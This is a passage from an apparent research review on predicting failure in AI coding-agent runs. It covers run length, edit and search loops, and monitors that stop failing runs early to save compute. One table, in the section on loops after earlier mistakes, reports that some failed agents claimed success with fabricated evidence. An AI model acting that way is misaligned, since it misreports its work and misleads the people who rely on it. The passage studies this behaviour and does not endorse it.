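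Weaker models may show a larger difference. The same researchers examined 80,036 SWE-agent runs by three of Meta's Llama 3 models, and 83.3% of the runs failed. Final length alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.614. The paper doesn't specify whether this figure compares attempts by the same model on the same task, as most of its analysis does, or pools all the runs. If it compares attempts on the same task, the failed run was longer in about 61% of pairs. If it is pooled, the share on a single task is unknown and probably lower.

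Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues write elsewhere that length provides essentially no information once the model and task are fixed. This claim is broader than its evidence, which covers only how much text a run had accumulated after one to ten turns. At that stage, length predicted failure no better than chance among runs on the same task. But a run of average length at turn ten can still become unusually long, so the result is weak evidence about final length.

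For two small open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the researchers report an AUROC of 0.656 on complete runs, using a combination of features that includes the number of turns, error messages, repetition and the variety of tools used. Together, these features help distinguish failed from successful attempts at the same task, but the score doesn't show how much length contributes.

Results across models are consistent with a larger effect for weak ones. On LiveClawBench, a set of assistant tasks that includes work other than coding, researchers compared failed and successful runs by the same model on the same task, for 17 models. The two kinds of run tended to be harder to tell apart in stronger models (a correlation of −0.662). The AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and slightly below 0.5 for the two strongest. Most tasks had too few attempts to give a precise score for any one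 model, and the predictor again used more than length. The difference may arise because weak models leave obvious signs when they get stuck, while strong ones can finish an ordinary-looking run with a plausible but wrong patch.

Models also differ in how long their failed runs last. *ScienceIDE* reports that a Qwen model used up its time budget in 37.3% of attempts and that its failed attempts averaged 48.5 minutes. Claude Haiku never ran out of time, and its failed attempts averaged 7.7 minutes. These figures make it unlikely that one rule about length would suit both models. They can't show whether either model's failed runs are longer than its successful ones, because they pool different tasks and leave out the length of successful runs.

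The best estimate of the remaining link between run length and failure therefore applies to only one agent. For Qwen3-Coder-480B in OpenHands, with length measured in shell commands, holding the task fixed removes about six-sevenths of the pooled link, and the failed run is then longer only slightly more often than not. More of the link may remain for the Llama 3 models, perhaps enough that the failed run is longer in three pairs out of five. For stronger models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only evidence here is token use averaged over eight models, which shows no clear tendency for longer attempts to fail. None of these studies reports final length for repeated runs by a leading model of late 2026, such as Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

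A long run is still a warning sign of failure when we know nothing about the task, because long runs come disproportionately from hard tasks. But the length of a particular attempt adds little information about whether it will fail once we know how often the same agent solves that task.

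## Which repeated actions go with failure?

SWE-agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed the Django task django-15128 after 56 steps. Its last 15 actions were a cycle of edit, run and error, with nearly identical code each time. Thakur (2026) quotes several of the final steps in *What 48,000 AI Agent Trajectories Reveal*. At step 47, the agent commented that "the changes look good" and that its simplified script should now reproduce the bug. It repeated the phrase at step 49, after adding a configuration for the app, and at step 51, after changing how the script registered the app. At step 53, it returned to a simplified script and described it in almost the same words as at step 47.

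All four comments are about the agent's own script for reproducing the bug, so it was spending these steps on that script and not on Django's code. Thakur estimates the agent had been stuck for more than 30 steps. The same agent solved a different Django task in 18 steps, and each step Thakur quotes from that run introduces something new, such as a class, an import or the right way to run Django's tests.

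Thakur chose these two runs as illustrations, and they involve different tasks. They can't show whether repetition is more common in failed runs, either in general or among runs on the same task.

### Loops, stalls and harmless repetition

A loop is a stretch in which an agent repeats the same or nearly the same action without using the result. A stall is a stretch in which it keeps acting but gets no closer to a working patch. The end of the django-15128 run was both a loop and a stall. An agent that reads twenty different irrelevant files is stalled but not looping.

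A program can find repeated actions in a log, but each kind has a harmless version that looks similar:

| Pattern | What the agent does | Harmless version |
|---|---|---|
| Edit loop | Keeps changing the same code and getting errors | Improves a patch after each test |
| Repeated command | Runs exactly the same shell command again | Reruns a test after an edit |
| Repeated search | Searches for the same text or rereads the same file | Rereads a file because the scaffold has shortened the old output |
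| Scattered edits | Changes several files early in the run | Makes a fix that really does span several files |
| Stall | Acts without getting closer to a working patch | Rules out wrong explanations before finding the right one |

Scattered edits don't repeat a single action, but they may also be a sign that the agent doesn't know where the bug is.

### Edits that keep failing

The first figures on edit loops come from Yang and colleagues' 2024 study of SWE-agent. SWE-agent checks the syntax of every edit and discards any that would introduce a serious error. With GPT-4 Turbo, 1,185 of 2,294 runs had at least one such failed edit. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failure the chance fell to 57.2%. These rates imply that the share of attempts that failed the first time, x, was about 22%, because (1 − x) + 0.572x = 0.905.

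Difficult edits, such as long ones with complicated indentation, are more likely to fail the first time, so they make up a larger share of the edits that need a second attempt. This could explain the fall to 57.2% even if one failed edit doesn't make the next more likely to fail.

Yang and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort 248 failed runs into nine categories, and its labels matched the researchers' own on 87% of a hand-labelled sample. It attributed 23.4% of the failures to cascades of failed edits and 52.0% to fixes that were wrong or too narrow. So even for the early model that produced these runs, most failures had main causes other than failed edits.

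How often an agent repeats itself also depends on the scaffold. SWE-agent resent the same command more often when the syntax checker's error message didn't show what the rejected edit would have looked like. Removing the checker lowered the share of tasks resolved from 18.0% to 15.0%. This tests a scaffold change directly, but the difference is only nine tasks out of 300 and could be due to chance.

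An edit loop does not always end in failure. Mehtiyev and Assunção describe two agents that each took 32 steps on the same task in astropy, an astronomy library. CodeSweep with Kimi K2 explored the code, went through a cycle of patches and failures, and then got a passing test. SWE-agent with GPT-4 began patching at step 1 and kept getting errors until the end. A program that looked only for repeated patches and errors might have flagged both runs partway through.

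Bouzenia and Pradel measured repetition by labelling every pair of consecutive actions in their 120 runs. They counted an action as a repeat if it had the same parameters as the previous one and no new effect, such as rerunning a test without changing the code. Repeats made up 11.3% of pairs in RepairAgent's failed runs and 5.3% in its successful ones. The figures were 7.3% and zero for AutoCodeRover, and 1.3% and 0.5% for OpenHands. Because these are rates, they don't rise just because a run is longer.

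The samples are small, and the failed and successful runs involve different tasks. Exact repeats were also rare in OpenHands, at 1.3%. At that rate, a failed run of 30 iterations contains about 0.4 of them on average, so most failed runs probably contained none. Bouzenia and Pradel found more repetition in OpenHands' failures when they looked at types of action instead of identical actions. The agent explored and searched several times in a row, or kept testing and fixing without going back to gather information.

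Some agents reach the right code and then spoil it. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) reports that bad edits, rather than searches in the wrong place, were the most common reason for failure in SWE-agent and OpenHands (60–69%). In 39.7% of SWE-agent's bad-edit failures on SWE-bench, the agent overwrote the correct code or changed it back and forth, which would be roughly a quarter of all its failures. One group of these failures did not depend on run length, which makes an overlong history a less likely cause.

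Five of the saved intermediate edits exactly matched the official fix, so in at least those runs the agent wrote a correct fix and then overwrote it. But we can't tell how strongly overwriting is associated with failure from the share of failures that involve it, because successful agents may also overwrite good code and then restore it.

### Repeated searches and rereading

Newer models also repeat searches. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) applied fixed rules to 2,500 runs on SWE-bench Verified. The runs used three scaffolds: Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4, and OpenCode with Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 or GLM-5. The table shows how often four patterns appeared.

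| Pattern | Rule | Resolved runs | Failed runs | Gap (points) | Gap expected from difficulty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search loop | At least 10 searches or file reads in a row, with no edit or test | 41.1% | 56.1% | 15.0 | 6.3 |
| Re-read churn | Same file read at least 3 times within 10 actions, with no edit to it | 34.0% | 44.7% | 10.7 | 5.4 |
| Tool oscillation | At least 2 read–edit–read cycles on one file, with the edit failed or later overwritten | 5.0% | 8.8% | 3.8 | 1.8 |
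| Redundant search | Same query at least twice within 10 actions | 9.6% | 11.4% | 1.8 | 1.1 |

All four patterns were more common in failed runs, but they were also more common on harder tasks. Search loops appeared in 34.2% of runs on tasks that human engineers expected to take under 15 minutes, and in 67.6% on tasks expected to take over an hour. The last column estimates the gap we would see if a pattern's frequency depended only on which of three difficulty levels the task was in. For search loops, that estimate is 6.3 points, compared with an observed gap of 15.0. The levels are rough, so differences in difficulty within them could explain some of the rest.

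The name "search loop" is also misleading, because the rule doesn't require repetition. An agent that reads ten different files in a row counts as having a search loop, even if it needed to read all of them. By the same figures, about 66% of runs with a search loop resolved the task, compared with 78% of runs without one.

Shu and colleagues then applied the rules unchanged to 1,330 runs on the Python tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark. Search loops were again more common in failed runs, and re-read churn was less strongly linked to failure. Tool oscillation and redundant searches were now more common in successful runs.

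Scaffolds also differed when running the same model. With Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, re-read churn appeared in 43.6% of OpenCode's runs and 16.9% of Claude Code's, although the two resolved similar shares of the tasks. A high rate of rereading may therefore be normal for one scaffold and unusual for another.

Unstable editing was a weak sign of failure when the researchers compared runs on the same task. They defined it as quick rewrites and repeated failed actions that did not appear in a successful run of the task. With GPT-5.4, 37.6% of failed runs in one scaffold showed unstable editing when compared with a successful run in another, but so did 31.4% in comparisons of the two scaffolds that were not limited to failed runs. For Opus 4.6, the figures were 15.4% and 13.2%.

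### One agent, one task

The blog analysis of Together AI's CoderForge runs is the best test of these patterns because it compares failed and successful attempts by the same agent at the same task. It looks for each pattern in the first 30% of a run. A pair of runs is informative if only one of them shows the pattern. If the pattern were unrelated to the outcome, it would appear in the failed run in about half of these pairs.

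| Pattern in the first 30% of a run | Informative pairs | Failed run shows it | Same, over all pairs, with ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical shell command run twice | 6,510 | 59.6% | at most 55.1% |
| 2 or more files edited | 5,555 | 58.0% | at most 53.6% |
| 3 or more files edited | 2,428 | 63.7% | at most 52.7% |
| 4 or more files edited | 934 | 67.7% | at most 51.3% |
| 5 or more files edited | 322 | 71.4% | at most 50.6% |
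| More than 5 shell commands other than tests | 11,369 | 57.5% | at most 56.9% |

The analysts report the third column. For scattered edits, it clearly shows that the more files an agent edits early, the more likely that attempt is to be the failed one. With three or more files, the figure was similar in CoderForge's other two task collections, at 58–63%.

The last column puts the results on the same scale as AUROC. The analysts report 12,286 informative pairs for one of their other measures, so there were at least that many pairs in total. Editing five or more files early is a strong sign of failure when only one run in a pair does it, but that happens in fewer than 3% of pairs. Repeated commands are a weaker sign but appear much more often, and they do slightly better over all pairs. Neither does much better than the number of shell commands, for which the share was 53%.

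As an example, the analysts compare a successful and a failed run from sepal_ui, a Python library. Both began by looking around the project. The successful run then found the tests, ran the failing test and eventually edited a single file. The failed run read the same test file without running it, searched the code three times in a row and then edited several files.

Scattered edits might go with failure because the agent is treating a symptom in several places instead of fixing its cause in one. Mehtiyev and Assunção describe an example from the plotting library matplotlib, where a figure's resolution doubled every time it was saved and reloaded on certain screens. The official fix changes three lines so that the program saves the original resolution. The best agent found the right file and understood the doubling, but tried to prevent it by editing four other files that control the display.

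### Problems with the 30% window

Because the window is 30% of a run, longer runs have longer windows and more chances to repeat a command. Suppose every step in every run has a 2% chance of repeating an earlier command. The window is 9 steps in a 30-step run and 27 steps in a 90-step run. The chance of at least one repeat is then 17% in the short run and 42% in the long one. If we pair a short run with a long one, the long run has the repeat in 78% of informative pairs, those where only one run has a repeat, even though the chance per step is the same in both.

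How much this inflates the 59.6% depends on how run lengths differ within a task. The failed run had more shell commands in only 53% of same-task pairs. If the ratio of the longer run's length to the shorter's is about the same whichever run failed, the window alone can't raise the share above 53%, so most of the result would not be due to the window.

But the differences in length may be lopsided. Some failed runs continue to the 100-step cap, while successful runs may be only slightly longer than the failed runs they exceed. In the example above, suppose the failed run is three times as long as the successful one when the failed run is longer, but the successful run is only about a fifth longer when the reverse is true. The failed run would then contain the repeat in about 66% of informative pairs, even with no difference in behaviour. This case is extreme, but it shows that window length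 could in principle explain the whole result.

Using the first 20 steps of every run instead of the first 30% would remove this problem, but the analysts don't report such a test. It would also make the measure usable during a run, because nobody can know the 30% cutoff until the run ends.

The same problem affects the number of files edited and the number of shell commands, since both can only grow as the window gets longer. It has much less effect on the share of early shell commands that run tests. In 56.3% of informative pairs, that share was below 40% in the failed run but not in the successful one. This effect is smaller than the one for repeated commands, but window length is less likely to have caused it.

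The definition of a repeated command probably hides part of the link with failure, because it includes any command that the agent runs twice, even a test that it sensibly reruns after an edit. Counting only repeats with no code change in between might show a stronger link.

The analysts tested more than 30 possible signs and highlighted six that passed their thresholds, so some of the weaker ones could be due to chance. In an early sample of 2,000 runs, a long opening thought seemed to predict failure, with a share of 59.5%, while the share for repeated commands was only 52.3%. In the full set of about 77,000 runs, the share for a long opening thought fell to 51.0%.

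### Repetition in the agent's reasoning

Thakur measured repetition in the agent's reasoning rather than its actions, using vocabulary richness, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Writing "the changes look good" once gives 4/4, or 1, while writing it four times gives 4/16, or 0.25. The django-15128 run used 127 different words out of 2,195, a ratio of 0.06.

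Among 2,904 SWE-agent runs, the quarter with the lowest vocabulary ratios resolved 10.7% of their tasks, compared with 60.2% for the quarter with the highest. Successful runs had a higher average ratio than failed runs, by 0.89 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen successful run would have a higher ratio than a randomly chosen failed run about 74% of the time.

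Part of this difference comes from length, because failed runs tend to be longer and longer texts reuse more words. After Thakur adjusted for length, the difference fell to 0.59, or about 66% of pairs. That was still the largest effect in the analysis, but the analysis doesn't hold the task fixed. If agents write more repetitively on hard tasks, difficulty could explain much of the remaining difference, as it did for the link between length and failure. Thakur acknowledges that comparing runs on the same task would be a stronger test.

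The effect also varied with the model. In OpenHands, it was 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.5 but only 0.22 for GPT-5, which corresponds to about 56% of pairs. Outsiders can't apply the measure to Claude Code or Codex because the reasoning in their logs is encrypted.

Thakur also found that the total number of errors had almost no link with the outcome (d = −0.14), but the change in error frequency during a run had a moderate one (0.43 after adjusting for length). Successful and failed runs had similar error rates until about the middle. In the final third, errors became much rarer in successful runs and stayed common in failed ones.

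This fits the idea that an agent can make many errors and still be progressing. It may also partly reflect the outcome, since an agent that has just fixed the bug will see fewer errors at the end. The link was inconsistent or close to zero in OpenHands. Thakur identified errors by searching for keywords, which can miss real errors and count outputs that merely mention one.

### Does a careful opening help?

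Among the 19 agents that Mehtiyev and Assunção compared, those that read and searched before editing tended to solve more tasks. The share of tasks an agent solved had a correlation of +0.68 with how late it made its first edit, −0.78 with the share of its first ten steps spent editing, and +0.50 with the share of all its steps spent on validation, such as running tests.

One exception is Trae, a scaffold running the model Doubao, which solved 78.5% of the tasks while using only 0.1% of its steps for validation. Doubao may have written correct patches without needing to test them.

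The CoderForge comparisons, which hold both the agent and the task fixed, give a different result for searching. In pairs where only one run searched before editing, that run was the failed one 52.5% of the time. Viewing a file before editing it was also slightly more common in failed runs (51.8%), and testing between edits was more clearly so (55.1%).

The analysts explain that failed runs go through more cycles of searching, editing and testing, so careful-looking habits have more chances to appear. This explanation is reasonable, but it applies equally to repeated commands, which the analysts treat as a real sign of failure.

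In CoderForge pairs where only one run made its first edit within the first 15% of its steps, that run was more often the failed one (57.2% of pairs). This agrees with the pattern across agents, although run length may again contribute, because an edit at step 9 falls within the first 15% of a 60-step run but not of a 50-step run.

Thakur's results show how the advantage of searching first can disappear. In the raw data, runs that searched before editing succeeded more often with all three models:

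| Model in SWE-agent | Searched first | Edited first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 25% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 18% |

But among tasks of similar difficulty, the advantage of searching first fell from 12–13 percentage points to 1–2. Agents searched first more often on easier tasks, perhaps because it was obvious what to search for. The model also mattered more than the first action, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better when it edited first than GPT-4 did when it searched first.

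These findings are compatible because a habit can be more common among good agents without being more common in any one agent's successful runs than in its failed ones. Suppose a strong agent solves 70% of its tasks and searches first in 90 of 100 runs, while a weak one solves 30% and searches first in 20 of 100. Suppose also that searching first makes no difference to either agent's chance of success. If we pool their runs, those that searched first still succeed 63% of the time and the others 34%, because most of the runs that searched first belong to the strong agent.

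In Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, real agents have stable habits of this kind. OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet made its first edit at about step 9.5, whether the official fix was simple or complex. Strong agents spent 35–37% of their steps on validation across all levels of complexity, while weak agents spent 12–19%. A late first edit therefore partly reflects which agent is working.

The same action can indicate something different within one agent's runs. An agent that always searches a little may search much more when it can't find the bug, so extra searching goes with failure even if searching is useful. Instructing a weak agent to search first also might not help, because it would copy a habit of stronger agents without gaining their ability to use what they find.

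### Loops as symptoms of earlier mistakes

A loop may also be a response to trouble that began earlier. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,794 runs on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Seven models in three scaffolds produced the runs, and 1,184 of them failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and two people checked each failed run and settled the final labels.

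In each failed run, the annotators marked the decisive error (the mistake that determined the outcome), lock-in (the point after which the agent never got back on course) and the first visible sign that something was wrong. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, lock-in at about step 12 and the first visible sign at about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps.

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without an error message, and the agent continued as if it had worked, building the whole site in the wrong directory. The first error appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to save the finished work to the repository. The steps in between would not have looked like a loop.

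What agents did after lock-in varied:

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of all steps after lock-in | Median further steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Runs checks that can't change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claims success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

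Repeating the same approach was the main behaviour in only 15% of failed runs, but it took up 29% of the steps after lock-in. Repairing the wrong problem took up another 39%. These behaviours help explain why some failed runs are so long, even though the main behaviour in most failed runs was something else. An agent that keeps repairing the wrong problem may try a different repair each time, so searching for identical commands could miss this behaviour.

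Annotators labeled a run as locked in only if they saw no later recovery, so every loop after lock-in ends in failure by definition. An agent that repeated a bad approach for ten steps and then solved the task would not appear in this table. Such recoveries may be common, because 71% of successful runs recovered from at least one error.

Zhao and colleagues argue that successful agents differ mainly in how they respond to errors. About the same share of successful and failed runs received a visible error signal (74% and 72%), but 92% of successful runs responded to at least one signal while recovery was still possible, compared with 37% of failed runs. Part of this gap comes from how they measured it. A successful run can recover until it ends, while the median failed run could no longer recover after about step 12, typically before any visible signal had appeared, so many failed runs had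 little or nothing to respond to in time.

An experiment that interrupted loops could help show whether they cause failures or only follow from earlier mistakes. Thakur reports that developers at LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, saw agents try small variations of the same broken approach ten or more times, and added code to the scaffold that detects this and intervenes. Tuning the scaffold raised their benchmark score by 13.7 percentage points, but Thakur gives no separate figure for loop detection. In the runs that Zhao and colleagues annotated, stopping a loop after lock-in would have saved steps, but it would have rescued the run only if the agent also found and corrected its earlier mistake.

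## Can failure be predicted early enough to act on it?

A monitor is a program that reads an unfinished run and scores how likely it is to fail. When the score is high, the scaffold can stop the run, start a new attempt or call in a person. The possible savings are large because the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues annotated typically became unrecoverable long before they ended. Several monitors do save money, but researchers disagree about whether monitors detect attempts that are going wrong or mostly detect hard tasks. The answer affects how to respond to a high score.

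### How a monitor is built

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, built a monitor from 11 runs on each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The agent was Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B in mini-swe-agent, a pared-down scaffold, with a cap of 100 steps. They cut each run at many points and showed the monitor only material from before the cut: the task description, the last eight steps and the most recent step that changed the code. The monitor is a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, compared with the agent's 27 billion, so it adds little compute.

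Each cut run in the training data is labeled by whether the full run succeeded. This label is a crude measure of progress at the cut, since a run that failed at step 90 may have been going well at step 30. Wang and colleagues therefore also replayed each run's commands up to the cut, ran the benchmark's tests on the unfinished patch, and used the share of bug-related tests that passed as a second training target. A live monitor can't run the hidden tests, so it has to estimate that share from the text. The researchers also trained the monitor to rank failed runs above successful ones on the same task at a similar stage, so that it would not rely on task difficulty alone.

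Finally, the researchers set a threshold for alarms. A false alarm stops a run that would have succeeded, so they chose the settings that caught the most failures while stopping no more than a target share of successful runs. The monitor raises an alarm only after high scores at several steps, and never in the first 20 steps, where its scores are noisy.

The table shows the share of all tokens saved when the target was to stop 5% of successful runs. AgentStop is an earlier monitor that uses signals such as the probabilities the agent's model assigned to its own words. Gemini's provider doesn't reveal these probabilities. The duration rule uses only the number of steps so far.

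| Agent's model | Fail-Fast | AgentStop | Duration rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.7% | 10.2% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 20.4% | 12.5% | 11.4% |
| Gemma4-31B | 14.6% | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.0% | n/a | 12.0% |

Wang and colleagues trained this monitor only on runs by Qwen3.6-27B, so the savings on the other three models show that it transfers. For Qwen3.6-27B, the percentages correspond to 500 test runs, of which 333 would have succeeded and 167 would have failed if left to finish. Fail-Fast stopped 51 of the failures and the duration rule stopped 33, but each also stopped 16 runs that would have succeeded. Losing those 16 lowers the share of tasks resolved from 66.6% to 63.4%. Tokens per resolved task therefore fall by about 16% with Fail-Fast, less than the 20.4% cut in total tokens, and by about 7% with the duration rule.

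With Qwen3.5-9B, Fail-Fast and the duration rule stopped the same number of runs that would have failed and the same number that would have succeeded. Fail-Fast saved more with this model only because it stopped runs sooner.

### Trained monitors against model judges

A simpler approach is to ask a leading model whether a run is going well. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared six such judges with a small trained monitor. The monitor, also called StopLoss, averages the scores of five copies of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on final outcomes from 4,867 tasks. It scores a run at step 5 and every three steps after that, using the step number and the last three actions with their results.

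Liang and colleagues set the threshold using the highest score each successful run reached, because a single score above the threshold ends a run. With 20 successful runs, for instance, a threshold between the two highest of these scores would stop one run, or 5%.

The judges read the same excerpts and estimated the chance of failure. These results cover 425 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with the cost of monitoring included in the last column:

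| Agent's model | Monitor | Successes kept | Failures stopped | Cost of monitoring | Change in cost per resolved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | StopLoss | 99.0% | 5.0% | $0.44 | −4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Luna | 90.8% | 14.3% | $4.18 | +8.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.8% | 20.2% | $33.20 | +116.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | StopLoss | 100.0% | 0.0% | $0.44 | +0.2% |
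| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 | 95.7% | 32.3% | $127.13 | +34.7% |

The judges caught more failures but cost too much. The 425 GPT-5.6 Luna runs cost $28.44 in total, and monitoring them with GPT-5.6 Sol cost more than that.

Liang and colleagues give a formula for when stopping runs early saves money. Let g be the share of the agent's cost that stopping avoids, m the cost of monitoring as a share of the agent's cost, and r the share of successful runs stopped. The cost per resolved task is then multiplied by (1 − g + m)/(1 − r), which is below 1 only if g > m + r. With Claude Opus 5, stopping avoided 16.0% of the agent's cost, but monitoring added 44.9% and 4.3% of successful runs were stopped, so the cost per resolved task rose by 35% (1.289/0.957 = 1.35).

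The formula values a lost patch at the average cost of producing one, about 9 cents for GPT-5.6 Luna. The table's figures imply that StopLoss saved about $1.55 and lost three working patches, or roughly 50 cents per lost patch. Most people who need a bug fixed would not give up a working patch to save that much. The saving also came from only six runs, 5.0% of the 119 failures.

StopLoss saved much more on 213 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, where it cut GPT-5.6 Luna's cost per resolved task by 24.2%. But it stopped 40 of the 144 successful runs (27.8%), although Liang and colleagues had set the threshold to stop at most 5%. They suggest that longer runs get more checks and so more chances of a false alarm. But the median successful run lasted 16 steps instead of 13 and had four checks instead of three, so length can't explain much of the rise. Most of the rise probably comes from StopLoss giving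 higher scores to successful runs on these unfamiliar tasks.

Judges can save more than they cost when the runs are expensive. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, using Claude Opus 5 as the judge lowered the cost per resolved task by 26.5%, close to StopLoss's 30.6%. The judge also kept more of the successful runs (95.3% against 91.6%) and stopped more of the failing ones (31.1% against 19.8%).

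### Hard tasks or bad attempts?

A score can look accurate by reflecting only how hard each task is, without using anything from the run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues show this with their two Django tasks, one solved in nine of ten attempts and the other in one of ten. Suppose a predictor gives every run of the easy task a failure score of 0.1 and every run of the hard task 0.9. Pairing each failed run with each successful run gives 100 pairs. The failed run scores higher in 81 pairs and lower in 1, and the other 18 are ties between runs of the same task. With ties counted as half, the AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90 overall, but it is 0.50 within each task because all runs of a task have the same score.

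In large datasets, failure can also be predicted without any data from the run itself. For the SWE-agent runs by Llama 3 models, a score based only on how often the same model failed the task in its other runs had a pooled AUROC of 0.945. EarlyEval, the released predictor, reached 0.72 on runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B before the agent had done anything.

When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared only runs by the same model on the same task, early predictions scored between about 0.50 and 0.55. They tried their own classifiers, EarlyEval and a reconstruction of Automata, a system that models a run as a sequence of states. They also trained predictors on the internal activity of two open models, which ordinary logs don't contain. That activity encoded the repository and the length of the text so far almost perfectly, but predicted the outcome of attempts at the same task with an average AUROC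 of only about 0.51.

Some published results also rely on information that a live monitor can't have. Automata's original test uses the first quarter of a run, and the CoderForge analysis uses a 30% window, but neither can be measured until the run has ended. Automata's AUROC was 0.630 with the first quarter of each run and 0.566 with a fixed number of turns that provided about the same amount of data.

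Neither Wang and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues report a score that compares attempts at the same task. StopLoss had an AUROC of 0.642 at step 5 for GPT-5.6 Luna, but that model attempted each task once, so the AUROC compares only runs on different tasks.

If a dataset contains several models, a predictor can also score well by recognising the weak ones. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, tested this on 3,492 SWE-bench Verified runs by seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Their predictors read the run but not the task description or the model's name. Among the 2,840 runs still going at step 20, these were the pooled scores:

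| What the score uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model's name | 0.567 |
| The model's name and the length of the text so far | 0.607 |
| The last eight steps | 0.624 |
| Everything up to step 20 | 0.630 |
| The task's failure rate among 16 other models | 0.924 |

Predictors that took the run as input did not perform significantly better than one that used the model's name and the text length. When Shi and Assunção added a predictor's score to task difficulty and model ability, the AUROC changed by −0.001, and they found no measurable benefit in any of 18 versions.

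The predictors seem to have mostly identified which model was running rather than how the attempt was going. When a weaker model failed a task and a stronger one solved it, they ranked the failed run as more likely to fail in 68–69% of pairs. When the stronger model failed and the weaker one succeeded, they did so in only 42%. A predictor that tracked the attempt itself should do better than chance in both cases.

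Each model attempted each task only once, so this study can't directly test whether a predictor can separate one model's good and bad attempts. The study also tested mostly simple classifiers based on word frequencies. The result still matters for any monitor trained on data from several models, but it doesn't apply to Fail-Fast's single-model scores, because the model's identity is constant there.

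### When the signal grows

Failed and successful attempts become easier to tell apart later in a run, especially with weaker models. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues followed the same Llama 3 runs, all at least ten turns long, so that short runs dropping out couldn't affect the comparison. The within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. At turn ten it was 0.636 for the smallest Llama model and 0.569 for the largest. For Qwen3-Coder-480B, a stronger model, the AUROC stayed at chance through turn 20.

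Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, looked for the same growth in 147,002 runs. These came from Qwen3-Coder-480B, Qwen3.5-122B and MiniMax-M2.5 in OpenHands, and from Qwen3.5-122B in SWE-agent. The researchers measured progress by the number of tokens in the log, counting each token once and ignoring rereading. After 20,000 tokens, the within-task AUROC was about 0.50 for all four agents. For Qwen3-Coder-480B it then rose slowly:

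| Tokens in the log | Within-task AUROC | Runs still going |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.49–0.50 | Nearly all |
| 30,000 | 0.52 | 93% |
| 40,000 | 0.54 | 69% |
| 60,000 | 0.56 | 23% |

By 20,000 tokens, 88% of the Qwen3-Coder runs had run a test and 33% had edited code. That is enough activity for some difference between runs to show, but a monitor can't judge whether a test was informative from the fact that it was run.

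Srinivasan and colleagues also measured what share of the locations changed in the official fix each finished patch also changed. Even this measure, which requires both the final patch and the official fix, had a within-task AUROC of only 0.62. Many failed attempts evidently change the right part of the code but get the details wrong. Such failures would be hard to detect at any stage with a monitor that has no access to the official fix.

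This timing fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that the first visible sign of trouble typically appears at about step 16, well after the decisive error. Fail-Fast allows no alarms in the first 20 steps, which may therefore be one reason it works as well as it does.

### How accurate would a monitor have to be?

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimated how accurate early failure prediction needs to be by replaying recorded runs of the model Laguna-XS.2 on 250 tasks under a fixed token budget. A scheduler chose which task to attempt next, using a related model's success rates and the results so far. They then added simulated monitors of known accuracy that could stop a run after five turns and free the remaining tokens for other attempts.

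Stopping runs increased the number of tasks solved only when the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. The actual monitor, a version of Automata, lowered the total by 0.6 to 4.2 tasks, which is within the range of chance. In a similar replay of Qwen3-Coder-480B's runs, even a perfect monitor didn't help until the budget reached 25 million tokens, probably because a scheduler with a small budget picks tasks that the agent nearly always solves, leaving few failures to stop.

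These thresholds depend on the scheduler used for comparison, which was already good at avoiding hard tasks and which the monitor had to improve on. The scheduler also used each task's average cost from the recorded runs, which would not be available for a new bug report. Without such a scheduler, a weaker monitor might be worth using. The thresholds also apply to a decision after five turns, while Fail-Fast waits at least four times as long.

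### Does starting again work better?

Stopping a run to try again helps only if the new attempt is more likely to succeed than the old one. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, show that a monitor's accuracy is little help in judging this. Suppose 50 of 100 runs would fail, and a monitor flags 45 of the failures and 5 of the successes, which makes it 90% accurate. If we restart all 50 flagged runs and the agent can't solve any of those tasks with the remaining budget, we lose five successes and gain nothing. If 80% of the new attempts succeed, we get 40 successes instead of five. The same monitor can therefore lower the success rate by 5 points or raise it by 35.

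A run's log may not show whether it is better to continue or restart. Suppose an agent has made ten calls without solving a task, and its log could look the same in either of two cases. If attempts at that task succeed on the first call or never, the run is hopeless and a new one might succeed. If attempts always succeed on the eleventh call, restarting abandons a run that was about to succeed.

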